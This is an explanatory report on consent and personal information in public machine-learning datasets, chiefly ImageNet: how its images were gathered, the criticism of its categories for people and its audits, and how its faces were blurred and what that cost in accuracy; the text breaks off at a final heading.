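# Consent and personal information in public AI datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and GLUE

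## How people's pictures and words get into public datasets

A public dataset is a collection of images, texts or other records released for others to download. Machine-learning researchers use these datasets to train models, which are programs that learn from examples. They also use them as benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare models. Makers of image datasets usually take their material from the web, where people put it for other reasons, and many of the people who appear in it never learn that it was reused. In 2021 the makers of ImageNet, the best known of these datasets, produced a version of its most used part with the faces blurred, after researchers had publicly criticised the collection of images without consent.

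### Three datasets

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Deng, Dong and colleagues at Princeton University introduced it in *ImageNet* (2009), with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories and a plan to reach about 50 million images. They wanted to give researchers enough sorted pictures to build better programs for searching, organising and recognising images. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). This full collection is called ImageNet-21K. From 2010 the team also ran a yearly image recognition contest on a subset of 1,000 categories, which has held 1,431,167 images since 2012. Most researchers who write "ImageNet" mean this subset, ImageNet-1K.

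CIFAR-100 is much smaller. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto made it in 2009 for training and testing image classifiers. It has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, 600 for each of 100 classes. The pictures are a labelled selection from 80 Million Tiny Images, an older collection gathered through search engines. Five of the classes listed in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* are people: baby, boy, girl, man and woman. A person is therefore the subject of 3,000 pictures.

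GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine tests of how well a program understands English sentences, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable or whether two questions mean the same thing. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built these tests from existing datasets that other researchers already considered challenging. The sentences come from sources including film reviews, news sites, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer website Quora, which alone supplied about 364,000 training pairs. A person can enter such a collection as the writer of a sentence or as someone mentioned in it.

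### How ImageNet's makers collected the pictures

The ImageNet team began with a list of categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into sets of synonyms, or synsets, and arranges these in a hierarchy. A husky, for example, is a working dog, which is a dog, which is a carnivore. The twelve branches ready in 2009 covered subjects such as animals, vehicles, furniture and flowers, but not people. The full collection later included a branch for people. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, a group that includes several of ImageNet's makers, counted 2,832 categories of people, containing about 1.2 million images, or roughly 8.3 per cent of the total. When the team chose its categories, it had no pictures yet and so nobody to ask for consent, but deciding to illustrate a word like "bridegroom" with several hundred photographs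 already meant deciding to gather photographs of strangers.

The team then searched for candidate images by sending each synset's synonyms as queries to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand results per query, so the team added more queries. They appended a word from the parent category where WordNet's definition contained it ("whippet" also became "whippet dog"), and they translated the queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average. Deng and colleagues did not name the engines, but *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), a later reconstruction of the procedure, lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and the photo-sharing site Flickr. The procedure as the team describes it has no step for writing to the person who posted a picture or finding out who is in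 it.

Only about one search result in ten showed what the query asked for, so people had to check them. The team hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the definition of a synset, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and picked out every image that contained the object. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which describes repeating the procedure to build a new test set, reports that workers saw 48 images at a time. Several workers voted on each image, with the number of votes depending on how hard the category was. To set that number, the team first had at least ten workers judge a sample of images from each synset, then used their votes to estimate how likely an image was to be correct for a given tally. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97 per cent chance of a correct image for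 "cat", but only 83 per cent for "Burmese cat". Independent checkers later found that, on average, 99.7 per cent of labels were right across 80 sampled categories.

That quality control is impressive, but it all concerns the object. The team encouraged workers to accept images whatever else was in the scene, because varied pictures make better training material. A photograph of a beer bottle with a drinker behind it is therefore a correct photograph of a beer bottle. Most people in ImageNet-1K are incidental in this way, since only three of its 1,000 categories (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player) are of people. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, still found at least one face in 17 per cent of its images. Workers looked at every one of those images before it entered the collection. That was the one occasion when somebody might have noticed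 the person, but the task gave workers no reason to.

The last step was to release the dataset. The ImageNet team states on the project's website that it does not own the copyright of the images and only compiles an accurate list of web images for each synset. Researchers must accept terms of access to get the full set of files, while the 1,000-category subset is also available on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. ImageNet's terms allow only non-commercial research and educational use, and require researchers to defend Princeton and Stanford against any claim that arises from that use, including claims over copyrighted images. None of the seven clauses in the terms mentions the people in the pictures.

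### One wedding photograph, from upload to training set

*From Human to Data to Dataset* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2023) describes an invented events photographer whose Flickr page of weddings and birthdays ends up in several datasets. The example shows how many parties can handle a picture. The names used for those parties below come from *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a much larger web-scraped collection.

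Suppose a couple marry in 2007 and hire a photographer. The couple and an aunt at the edge of one picture are data subjects, the people a picture is about. The photographer, who normally holds the copyright, is the data owner. A studio assistant, the uploader, puts forty of the pictures on Flickr to attract customers. Flickr is the site host and decides how visitors may view and copy them. The couple may have agreed to the studio's advertising, or may never have seen the page, and the aunt almost certainly hasn't agreed to it or seen the page.

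A year or two later the ImageNet team, the curators, search for "bridegroom" and the groom's picture is among the results. A few online workers, the annotators, see it among 47 other pictures and correctly mark it as a bridegroom. Princeton and Stanford, the distributors, offer it for download with the rest of the dataset. A doctoral student, the dataset user, trains a model on it, and the groom's face helps the model learn to recognise bridegrooms. In ImageNet-1K, 97.5 per cent of bridegroom images show at least one face, the highest share of any category.

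The photographer has met the couple, and the assistant could look up their address. The curators, and everyone who handles the picture after them, have had no dealings with the couple. This matters most if the couple change their minds. If they ask the studio to take the picture down, the assistant can delete it from Flickr that afternoon, but the copies remain. Scheuerman and colleagues, who examined 125 image datasets built from public sources, observe that researchers often download a dataset once and never check whether the originals have been deleted. Of those datasets, 75 could be downloaded free without filling in a form, so nobody could list who has a copy. Another 22 took material from earlier datasets, which adds another curator and another round of copying.

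Text enters public datasets in much the same way, with an extra stage for GLUE. A person writes a question on Quora, the company releases a file of question pairs, and Wang and colleagues include that file in their benchmark. When a journalist writes a news story about a court case, the defendant is the data subject, but the story can enter a dataset without anyone speaking to the defendant.

### Licence, site terms, visibility and consent

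Arguments about such cases often go wrong because the speakers treat four separate things as one.

| | Who decides | What it settles | In the wedding example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright licence | The copyright holder, usually the photographer | Whether others may copy and reuse the picture as a work | The photographer lets anyone reuse the picture with credit |
| Site terms | The site host | What visitors and their programs may do on the site | Flickr sets rules for downloading |
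| Public visibility | Whoever controls the page settings | Who is able to look | The assistant leaves the album open to everyone |
| Consent | The data subject | Whether a particular use of that person's data may go ahead | The couple and the aunt agree to a named use, and may change their minds |

Consent here means a person's informed, specific and revocable agreement. A licence is not the consent of the person pictured, because that person did not grant it. Creative Commons licences, for example, are standard forms that authors use to allow reuse in advance. Eight of the 125 datasets that Scheuerman and colleagues examined used only material under such licences. The makers of these eight took more care than most over copyright, but the people pictured still had no say.

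A video's licence can also conflict with the terms of the site that hosts it. V3C, a video collection, uses videos from Vimeo rather than YouTube for this reason. YouTube lets uploaders attach a Creative Commons licence to a video, but its own terms forbid downloading the file, which a curator who read only the licence would miss.

Consent is rare in this field. In the same sample of 125 datasets, the makers of only two mention it. One group obtained permission from 50 data subjects, though it is unclear whether the friends who also appear had agreed, and the other asked the copyright holders. This is not an exact rate for the whole field, because the researchers included some datasets for being famous or controversial, and makers may ask permission without recording it. But the researchers picked 88 of the 125 at random from a larger list, and poor record-keeping is unlikely to explain so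 low a figure.

### Public pictures and the setting they came from

Personally identifiable information, or PII, is information that identifies a person, alone or in combination with other information, such as a face, a name, an address or an identity number. Personal data is the wider term in European Union law, which defines it as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The groom's face is PII. A photograph of the couple from behind, with the church and the date in the caption, is personal data even though it shows no face, because a neighbour could work out who they are. The definition also covers information that is already public, although some American state laws treat public information differently.

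That difference reflects an old dispute over whether people keep any claim to privacy in what others can already see. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, holds that they do. Her theory of contextual integrity, as Hong and colleagues summarise it, judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which it takes place, rather than simply by whether the information is private or public. Applying it means asking who passes the information on, to whom, about whom, and on what understanding. A photographer who shows a wedding picture to guests and possible customers follows the norms of the trade, and the couple could have predicted it. If the same picture goes into a file of bridegrooms for training software, the recipient and purpose are different, and nothing in the original setting led the couple to expect it. On this view, the second flow can wrong them even though it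 reveals no secret.

Legal scholars use the phrase "practical obscurity" for the protection people have when information about them is public but scattered and hard to find. One wedding album among billions of photographs has a good deal of this protection. A curator who gathers and labels thousands of such pictures removes some of it. Clearview AI removed far more when it scraped social media photographs to build a face-recognition database, which regulators in several countries found unlawful. Critics of scraping often cite the case, but it is only partly comparable to ImageNet, whose makers had the much milder purpose of recognising objects.

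Other researchers think that openly published material is fair to study. Some argue that whoever posts a picture accepts that strangers will use it. The makers of one dataset of faces from Hot-or-Not, a site where visitors rated people's looks, wrote that users who submit a photo "waive their privacy expectations". Many research ethics boards at American universities do not count scraping public web data as research on human subjects, so they exempt it from review. Another argument is that scraping serves the public interest, because outsiders use it to audit large websites, and a general ban would let the companies that own those sites decide who may examine them.

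The waiver argument has some force when the person pictured also uploaded the photo and holds its copyright, but none for the aunt at the wedding, who posted nothing. The ethics boards' practice shows that a researcher may go ahead without review, but not whether the people concerned would mind. Earlier opinion surveys, which Scheuerman and colleagues review, suggest that people's answers vary with the type of data, the purpose and who is collecting it.

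Consent, however, is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that people already face more privacy notices than they can read, and cannot foresee what a company will infer from the data they hand over. Asking everyone pictured in ImageNet's 14 million photographs would also have been impossible in practice, so a rule requiring it would have prevented the dataset from existing in the form it took. The best of the three arguments for open use is that it allows auditing, but that argument depends on the purpose. A researcher who scrapes portraits to test whether a commercial face-recognition system fails more often on dark skin can defend the scraping by the purpose of the test, while someone who wants the same portraits to build such a system would need a different defence.

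## What critics found in ImageNet before the faces were blurred

In September 2019, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen described the part of the full ImageNet collection that holds photographs of people in *Excavating AI*. Few people outside computer vision had looked closely at these photographs before. Crawford and Paglen had spent two years examining hundreds of the image collections that researchers use to train AI systems, and ImageNet was their main example.

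### The categories for people

Crawford and Paglen counted 2,833 categories of people, one more than ImageNet's makers did. The largest were "gal", "grandfather", "dad" and "chief executive officer", each with more than 1,600 pictures. Many of the others named a job or hobby, such as hairdresser or Boy Scout. Some sorted people by race or nationality, and many judged them, with labels such as "failure", "hypocrite" and "kleptomaniac", as well as racist and misogynistic slurs. ImageNet's makers had taken these words from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, along with thousands of harmless ones. A dictionary entry for "loser" describes nobody in particular, but ImageNet applied the word to photographs of real people, including a child in sunglasses.

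Their main objection is that a photograph cannot show most of these things. A picture of a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat, one arm around her pregnant stomach, had the label "snob". ImageNet also had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors, though rank is not visible in a picture. Crawford and Paglen compare this with physiognomy, the discredited belief that a person's character shows in the face and body. They also object that ImageNet's makers took selfies and holiday photographs from search engines without people's knowledge, but most of the essay is about classification.

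Paglen's studio built a website, ImageNet Roulette, to let the public see the labels applied to pictures. When a visitor uploaded a picture, the site detected any faces in it and passed each one to a classifier that the studio had trained only on ImageNet's categories for people, with proper names removed. It then returned the picture with a box around each face and the classifier's label. If the site found no face, the classifier labelled the whole scene. Paglen calls the project "a provocation" in *ImageNet Roulette*. According to Euronews' *Everyday people* (2019), it drew wide attention on Monday 16 September 2019 in connection with an exhibition in Milan.

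ImageNet Roulette is good evidence of what a classifier learns from these labels. It is weaker evidence of harm already done, because it could only output labels from its training set, and Crawford and Paglen openly designed it to bring out the offensive ones. Most researchers used the contest subset, ImageNet-1K, which has three categories of people, none of them insulting. But the pictures and labels had been on the web for ten years, so anyone could have trained the same classifier for a less honest purpose.

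### How the ImageNet team cut the categories for people

The ImageNet team was already working on these categories. Yang and colleagues say they began their project on 1 September 2018, and in January 2019 they disabled downloads of everything except the contest subset. Crawford and Paglen noticed that the pictures had disappeared, and the only explanation was a maintenance notice. The team gave its reasons in a post on 17 September 2019, the day after ImageNet Roulette drew a crowd. It had already submitted a paper on the work for review in August, so the work was not a response to the publicity, though the timing of the post may have been.

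*Towards Fairer Datasets*, by Yang and colleagues, describes two rounds of judging. In the first, twelve graduate students from four countries reviewed the 2,832 categories and flagged a category as unsafe if it was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or sensitive, meaning that it might offend if applied wrongly. Sensitive categories included labels for religion and sexual orientation, as well as "orphan" and "separatist". The students did not grade how offensive a word was, because any category that might cause trouble was to be removed.

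In the second round, online workers rated the remaining categories for imageability, which psychologists define as "the ease with which the word arouses imagery". The team wanted these ratings because search engines return the most distinctive pictures even for a word that has no typical look. A search for "Bahamian", for example, mostly finds people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions, and a model trained on the results would learn a stereotype. Workers scored each word from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy). The team checked the workers with 20 words that had obvious answers, discarded the ratings of those who did badly, and averaged the rest. It recommended keeping only categories that scored 4 or more. "Rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20) passed, while "bookworm" (3.77) and "hobbyist" (1.20) failed.

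| Result | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| All categories for people | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

In a notice posted on its website on 11 March 2021, the team wrote that it had filtered out 2,702 categories (ImageNet, 2021), but the two rejected groups add up to 2,674. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, a history of the dataset's versions, report that the full collection went from 21,841 categories to 19,167, also a drop of 2,674. Their image totals fall by 1,043,587, exactly the number of images in the two rejected groups. The team therefore almost certainly removed 2,674 categories and kept 158. The team does not explain the difference of 28 in the notice, and it may be a slip or the result of a different way of counting. By either figure,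 the team removed about 95 per cent of the categories for people.

The ratings have weak points, several of which the team pointed out. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5 and "sister" 4.6, although a photograph can't show that a woman is somebody's sister. Workers probably found the words easy to picture because they had sisters and daughters. The label "safe" means only that a word is inoffensive, and the team warned that it may still be wrong to guess from a photograph whether the word fits someone. The team also wondered whether "bridegroom", another perfect 5, carried too many cultural assumptions to keep.

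Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would settle the deeper problems (The Art Newspaper, 2019). Their essay argues that there is no neutral way to sort people by appearance, so deleting offensive terms does not fix the main fault. Luccioni and Crawford later examined the reduced collection and found that many objectionable images and whole categories remained. Crawford was assessing a response to her own criticism, so she is not a disinterested judge, but the team's list of weak points gives her conclusion some support.

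Taking a dataset offline also prevents people from studying it to learn why a model trained on it behaves badly. Crawford and Paglen were among the first to face this problem. They had copied ImageNet before most of the deletion. The interests of the people pictured conflict with those of auditors, and Crawford and Paglen left it to later work to find a form of access that would serve both.

None of this dealt with consent. Yang and colleagues placed the privacy of the people pictured outside the scope of their paper, and the 133,697 images that passed both rounds still showed people whom nobody had asked for permission. The team even had online workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people in 13,900 pictures, so that users could draw a more balanced selection. It decided not to release these labels, and it designed its selection tool to leave out a tenth of the pictures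 from the smallest group each time, so that users could not work out a picture's label from its absence.

The removal did not change the contest subset. In the September 2019 post, the team acknowledged that people also appear by chance in pictures of pets, household objects and sports, but hoped the problem was smaller there.

### Prabhu and Birhane's audit of ImageNet-1K

Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined that part of ImageNet in *Large Datasets*. Vinay Prabhu worked at UnifyID, a technology company, and Abeba Birhane at University College Dublin. They released the audit in the summer of 2020 and published it at a computer-vision conference the following January as *Large Image Datasets* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2021). They used the standard of medical research, which requires informed consent even for photographs. In a table of six large image collections, including ImageNet, they listed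 the number of images obtained with consent as zero for each.

Critics ran existing models over the more than 1.3 million pictures, which were too many to look through by hand, and calculated dozens of measurements for each of the 1,000 categories.

| What they measured | Models | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people, age and gender | DEX and InsightFace, the latter with RetinaFace to find faces and ArcFace to analyse them | Estimates for each face, averaged by category |
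| Sexual content | NSFW-MobileNet-V2 | A score for each image, averaged by category |
| Meaning of the category names | GloVe, which turns words into lists of numbers, and UMAP, which draws these as a map | A map on which related words lie close together |
| Ease of recognition | ResNet-50 and NasNet-mobile | Classification accuracy for each category |

InsightFace found 101,070 people in 83,436 images. DEX, which makes more false detections, found 132,201 people in the training images alone. Prabhu and Birhane reported these figures as rates of 7.6 to 10.3 per cent, but they divided the number of people by the number of images. InsightFace found people in about 6 per cent of images. All of these rates are well below the 17 per cent of images in which Yang and colleagues later found faces, so the audit understated the problem.

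The age and gender estimates need more caution. InsightFace classed 73,746 people as men, with an average age of 33, and 26,840 as women, with an average age of 26. The two models agreed closely on the number of people in each category (a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), less well on gender (0.72) and poorly on age (0.57). Prabhu and Birhane consider gender classification from photographs scientifically flawed and open to abuse, and they acknowledged the moral paradox of using it in an ethics audit.

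Prabhu and Birhane used these rough scores mainly to decide where to look. The model for sexual content gives each picture a probability for each of five classes: drawings, neutral pictures, and three kinds of sexual picture. They added up the probabilities for the three sexual classes and averaged the totals over each category. Five categories of clothing stood out: bikini (0.86), two kinds of one-piece swimsuit (0.80 and 0.77), miniskirt (0.62) and brassiere (0.61). The other models classified most of the people in these categories as young women.

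This narrowed the search to about 7,000 images, which five volunteers, three men and two women, then examined by eye. They looked for four kinds of picture: beach photographs taken by voyeurs, photographs taken up a woman's skirt, exposed private parts and pornography. Prabhu and Birhane kept only the pictures on which all five volunteers agreed, which left 61 according to their appendix and 62 according to the summary card in the main text. They do not explain the difference. The bikini category held 24 voyeuristic beach photographs.

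The audit's total of 61 images is a minimum, because the volunteers saw only the shortlist and one dissenting vote was enough to exclude a picture. It amounts to about one in 21,000 of the 1.3 million images, which could fairly be called rare. The volunteers also had to judge consent from the picture itself, which is harder with a photograph taken on a beach than with one taken up a skirt. Context could also mislead them, as with an image in the kimono category that showed genitals and turned out to be a work by the Japanese photographer Nobuyoshi Araki. Prabhu and Birhane credited earlier journalism with revealing such material.

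Children were much easier to find. Prabhu and Birhane listed 30 categories with pictures of infants or children. Some are predictable, such as crib, cradle and bib, in which infants appear very often. Others include computer keyboard, screwdriver and soccer ball. A parent who posted a picture of a baby at a keyboard had no reason to think of it as a picture of a keyboard, and the baby could not have consented.

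They also checked whether the people in the background matched stereotypes. Among 17 categories of musical instrument, women appeared most often with the harp, cello, oboe, flute and violin, and men with the drum, banjo, trombone, trumpet and saxophone. Dog breeds showed a similar pattern. These patterns largely reflect who posts which pictures, but a model that learns to recognise a trumpet partly by the man holding it would reproduce the pattern in its answers.

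The finding most relevant to face blurring is that a face in ImageNet can lead to a name. Prabhu and Birhane submitted pictures from the dataset to reverse image search engines, which look for other pictures of the same face on the web and are open to anyone for a small fee. They easily identified people in the revealing photographs, most of them women, including teachers, medical staff and professors. Such a match could expose a woman to blackmail over a picture she never knew existed. Prabhu and Birhane told the curators privately and gave them an example, but published no names, numbers or locations, because publicity might have sent others looking for the same images. Other researchers therefore cannot check how often the method works, though it succeeded at least several times and required no special skill.

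### The remedies they proposed

Prabhu and Birhane warned that any quick fix could hide the problem, and set out six partial remedies. The most direct was to delete the pornographic and voyeuristic images and replace them with photographs of people who had agreed to pose and been paid. They cautioned that only rich institutions might be able to afford such a dataset, and that most of the people who posed for it might be poor.

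A second proposal was for auditors who find an identifiable person in a dataset to ask each search engine that accepts removal requests to remove the image. Removal breaks the link between the picture and the name but leaves the picture in the dataset. For future collections, the critics proposed training on artificial images, telling the workers who check candidate pictures to reject those that look unethical, and publishing each dataset with an audit card that lists its known faults. They also wanted review boards, like those that approve medical studies, to examine any large image collection before its makers build it.

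Prabhu and Birhane also recommended blurring faces with methods based on differential privacy, which adds random noise to data to provably limit what an observer can learn from it. The ImageNet team eventually used ordinary blurring, which offers no such guarantee. Prabhu and Birhane also wanted a way for researchers to report any face the process had missed, and they pointed to the Inclusive Images challenge, an image-recognition contest whose organisers had already blurred faces.

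### Whether the criticism led to the blurring

News reports and later histories often place the 2021 blurred version of ImageNet after the criticism, which suggests that the criticism led to the blurring. The dates partly support that conclusion.

| Date | ImageNet team | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Begins its project on the categories for people | |
| September 2019 | Announces the removal of categories (17th) | ImageNet Roulette draws wide attention (16th); *Excavating AI* appears (19th) |
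| October 2019 | Lists face blurring among its projects (13th) | |
| Spring 2020 | Fei-Fei Li takes part in the event at which Prabhu speaks | Prabhu presents the ideas behind the audit at Stanford |
| Summer 2020 | | Prabhu and Birhane release the audit |
| March 2021 | Announces the face-blurred version (11th) | Birhane and Prabhu complain that the team has not cited them |
| 2022 | Publishes the final paper, which cites the audit | |

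On 13 October 2019 the team added a short update to its September post, saying that other parts of its effort had included "blurring faces for privacy preservation" and that it planned to release a first set of updates by the end of the year. This was months before Prabhu's talk and even longer before the audit, so Prabhu and Birhane cannot have given the team the idea unless they had been in touch earlier in a way that neither side has described.

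The same update leaves open the possibility that the critics of 2019 influenced the decision to blur faces. The September post mentions people who appear by chance in ImageNet's pictures but does not mention blurring. Less than four weeks later, after the publicity over ImageNet Roulette, blurring was on the list. Perhaps the publicity prompted it, or perhaps the team had simply left it out of a post about the categories for people, which it described as only one aspect of its work. The critics and the team were also in contact before the essay appeared, since Crawford and Paglen thank Olga Russakovsky, a member of the ImageNet team, among those who gave them feedback and other help. Either side could have influenced the other before anything was public.

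The ImageNet team could have got the idea of blurring faces from earlier work, without its critics. In their paper on face obfuscation, Yang and colleagues cite Google's 2009 work on hiding faces and licence plates in Street View, and a dataset for self-driving cars that did the same.

The period between October 2019 and March 2021 is harder to judge. The team missed its own target by more than a year, and both the talk and the audit fell within that time. They may have given a stalled plan new urgency, or marking the faces in 1.4 million images and training models on the results may have taken longer than the team had expected. The public record fits both explanations, and choosing between them would require internal records, such as the date the team began marking faces.

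In its March 2021 notice, the team explained the change by saying that computer vision had moved from the laboratory into systems that affect people's daily lives, and that the new problem was to make it fair and protect privacy. The team named no critic, but this is weak evidence against outside influence, because organisations seldom credit the people who complained when they announce a change.

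Birhane and Prabhu objected within days. In an angry blog post that the technology news site VentureBeat reported on, they described several attempts to reach the ImageNet team and the spring 2020 talk, which they said included Fei-Fei Li, one of ImageNet's founders and a co-author of the paper on blurring. They urged the team to cite the critical work whose ideas the paper reflected, including ImageNet Roulette. They accused the team of erasing critical work that "might well have led to these corrective measures".

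Russakovsky told *Wired* that an updated version of the paper would cite the audit. The final version cites it twice, once for showing that ImageNet exposes people who appear beside other objects, and once for having "suggested face obfuscation as one potential solution". This settles the narrower dispute over credit, largely in the critics' favour, because researchers are expected to cite earlier work that proposed the same remedy for the same dataset. They are expected to do so even if they had the idea independently, so the citations are not an admission that the audit led to the blurring.

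## How ImageNet's faces were blurred, and what it cost in accuracy

Yang and colleagues released their paper on hiding the faces in ImageNet in March 2021 and published the final version in 2022. It covers only ImageNet-1K. They wanted to know whether the images would still be useful for training and comparing image classifiers once the faces were hidden. If blurring had made the models much worse, researchers would have had a strong reason to keep using the unblurred images.

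### Finding the faces

ImageNet's labels name the object in each picture but do not record where people appear, so the team first had to find every face in 1,431,093 images. Face-detection software makes mistakes, and paying people to do it all by hand would have been expensive, so the team ran the software first and paid people to correct its results.

The team first ran every image through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service that draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each face it detects. This takes about a day and costs about $1,500. Rekognition worked better than the other companies' services the team tried, especially on small faces and pictures with several people. Most of its false alarms were animal faces. It rarely missed a human face, and some of those it missed were badly lit or largely hidden.

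Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace used for ImageNet's original labels, then checked the boxes. They moved boxes that were slightly off, deleted wrong ones and drew new ones where the software had missed a face. Each box had to cover at least the mouth, nose, eyes, forehead and cheeks. Every batch of 50 images included three test images that the team had already checked and then deliberately given wrong boxes. A worker who made two mistakes on these test images had to start the batch again.

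The team involved people both to improve accuracy and because automated face analysis has known racial and gender biases. Blurring by software alone would probably have protected some groups better than others. The team describes its human check as a partial remedy, but it did not break down the remaining errors by race or gender, so the paper does not show how well the remedy worked.

The workers also drew boxes over nudity, sexual content, profanity and violence, using their own judgement about what counted. The team did not separate these boxes from the face boxes, so its total includes some areas that are not faces. To estimate how many, it checked all 1,350 training and validation images in the bikini category, where such boxes were likely to be common, and found them in only 25.

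The team marked 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, 17 per cent of the total, although only three of the 1,000 categories describe people. In 106 categories, more than half the images show a face.

| Group of categories | Images with at least one face |
|---|---|
| Clothing | 58.9% |
| Musical instruments | 47.6% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 35.3% |
| Insects | 1.8% |
| Birds | 1.7% |

About nine in ten of the images with faces contain fewer than five faces. Some sports pictures with crowds of spectators have 100 marked faces, the most that Rekognition returns for one image.

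### How many faces the process missed

To check the boxes, two graduate students inspected 50 validation images from each of 20 categories that the team expected to be difficult. Ten were randomly chosen mammal categories, included because the software tended to mistake animals for people. The other ten were the categories with the most detected faces, where the software was more likely to miss a face.

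| Errors per 50 images | Software alone | After workers' corrections |
|---|---|---|
| False boxes, all 20 categories | 5.50 | 1.25 |
| Missed faces, all 20 categories | 2.15 | 0.95 |
| Missed faces, the ten categories with most faces | 4.3 | 1.9 |

False boxes do little harm. The software put 32 of them on the 50 gorilla images, and the workers left seven in place, which blurred a few gorilla faces. A missed face leaves a person exposed, and the average over all 20 categories understates this problem because the software missed no human faces in the mammal pictures. In the ten categories with the most faces, it missed 43 faces in 500 images. The workers caught slightly more than half of these, leaving 19 unmarked. They caught five of ten in the volleyball pictures and only two of seven in the maypole pictures.

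These categories were chosen to be hard, so the error rate for the whole dataset should be much lower, though how much lower is unclear, partly because the team does not say how many faces the 500 images contained. *DataComp* (2023), which describes a research competition in choosing training data, reports a separate test of Rekognition on 3,293 random web images. Without human correction, Rekognition found all the clearly visible faces in about 94 per cent of the images that had any.

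### How the blurring works

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, in which the nearest count most. The radius sets how far the averaging reaches. Blurring only the inside of a box would leave a visible rectangle, so the team faded the blur out at the edges.

The method first enlarges each face box on every side by a tenth of the box's diagonal. It then makes a mask, a second image of the same size, with the value 1 inside the enlarged boxes and 0 everywhere else. It blurs both the photograph and the mask, using a radius of one tenth of the diagonal of the largest face box in the picture. Finally, it mixes the original photograph with its blurred copy:

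I_new = M_blurred × I_blurred + (1 − M_blurred) × I

I is the original photograph, I_blurred is its blurred copy and M_blurred is the blurred mask, which sets how much of each image goes into the result. Suppose a face box is 60 pixels wide and 80 high. Its diagonal is 100 pixels, so the box grows by 10 pixels on every side and the blur radius is 10 pixels. Suppose also that a pixel has a brightness of 200, on a scale from 0 to 255, and that it becomes 120 in the blurred copy.

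| Position of the pixel | Mask value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well inside the face | 1 | 1 × 120 + 0 × 200 | 120 |
| On the edge of the enlarged box | 0.5 | 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 200 | 160 |
| Far outside the box | 0 | 0 × 120 + 1 × 200 | 200 |

The mask falls smoothly from 1 to 0, so the blur appears as a soft patch with no border. The fading begins inside the box, so without the enlargement the original pixels would show through at the chin and forehead.

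The team based the blur radius for the whole picture on the largest face so that this face would be blurred enough, but such a wide blur also weakens the mask over much smaller faces. For a face one tenth the size of the largest, with no other faces near it, the formula gives a mask value of only about 0.12 at the centre. The pixel in the example would change from 200 to about 190, so the small face would look almost the same as before. Many faces that small probably have too little detail to be recognised anyway.

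The team also tested overlaying, which covers each face box with a grey patch in the average colour of the training images. Overlaying removes everything inside the box, while blurring leaves some information. Prabhu and Birhane had recommended methods with a formal privacy guarantee, but the team chose the simple methods of blurring and overlaying instead, partly because such guarantees can make a dataset less useful.

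### The loss in accuracy

To measure the effect on accuracy, Yang and colleagues trained 15 well-known image-classification networks. The oldest was AlexNet, which won ImageNet's contest in 2012, and several were versions of ResNet, which was still a standard choice for such comparisons. They trained each network separately on the original, blurred and overlaid images, and tested it on images treated in the same way. They ran each combination three times from different random starting points and averaged the results, for 135 runs in all.

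Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's first guess is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its first five guesses. The table gives both in per cent, and the losses in percentage points. Because of rounding, some losses differ by 0.1 from the difference between the accuracies shown.

| Network | Original | Blurred | Loss | Overlaid | Loss |
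|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, top-1 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 0.2 | 55.5 | 0.6 |
| MobileNet, top-1 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 1.0 | 64.3 | 1.0 |
| VGG19, top-1 | 72.4 | 71.5 | 0.8 | 71.2 | 1.2 |
| ResNet50, top-1 | 75.5 | 75.0 | 0.4 | 74.9 | 0.6 |
| ResNet152, top-1 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 0.6 | 77.0 | 0.9 |
| Mean of all 15, top-1 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 0.7 | 69.1 | 0.9 |
| Mean of all 15, top-5 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 0.4 | 88.4 | 0.7 |

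Blurring lowered top-1 accuracy by 0.7 points on average, which is about 350 more mistakes on the 50,000 validation images. By comparison, replacing ResNet50 with the larger ResNet101 gains 1.8 points. The loss for a single network can be smaller than the variation between runs, as it is for AlexNet. But all 15 networks did worse on blurred images by both measures, so the effect is almost certainly real, though small.

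According to the paper's abstract, accuracy fell by no more than 1.0 per cent. This holds for every top-5 result and for the top-1 results for blurring, where MobileNet lost the most. With overlaying, however, the four VGG networks lost 1.1 or 1.2 points of top-1 accuracy. ImageNet's page for the project still gives a limit of 0.68 per cent, from an earlier abstract that discussed only blurring. That figure matches the largest top-5 loss from blurring in the final paper. The team prefers top-5 accuracy, the official measure of the ImageNet contest, because many pictures show more than one object and a network can reasonably name an object other than the labelled one first.

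### Harmonicas and masks

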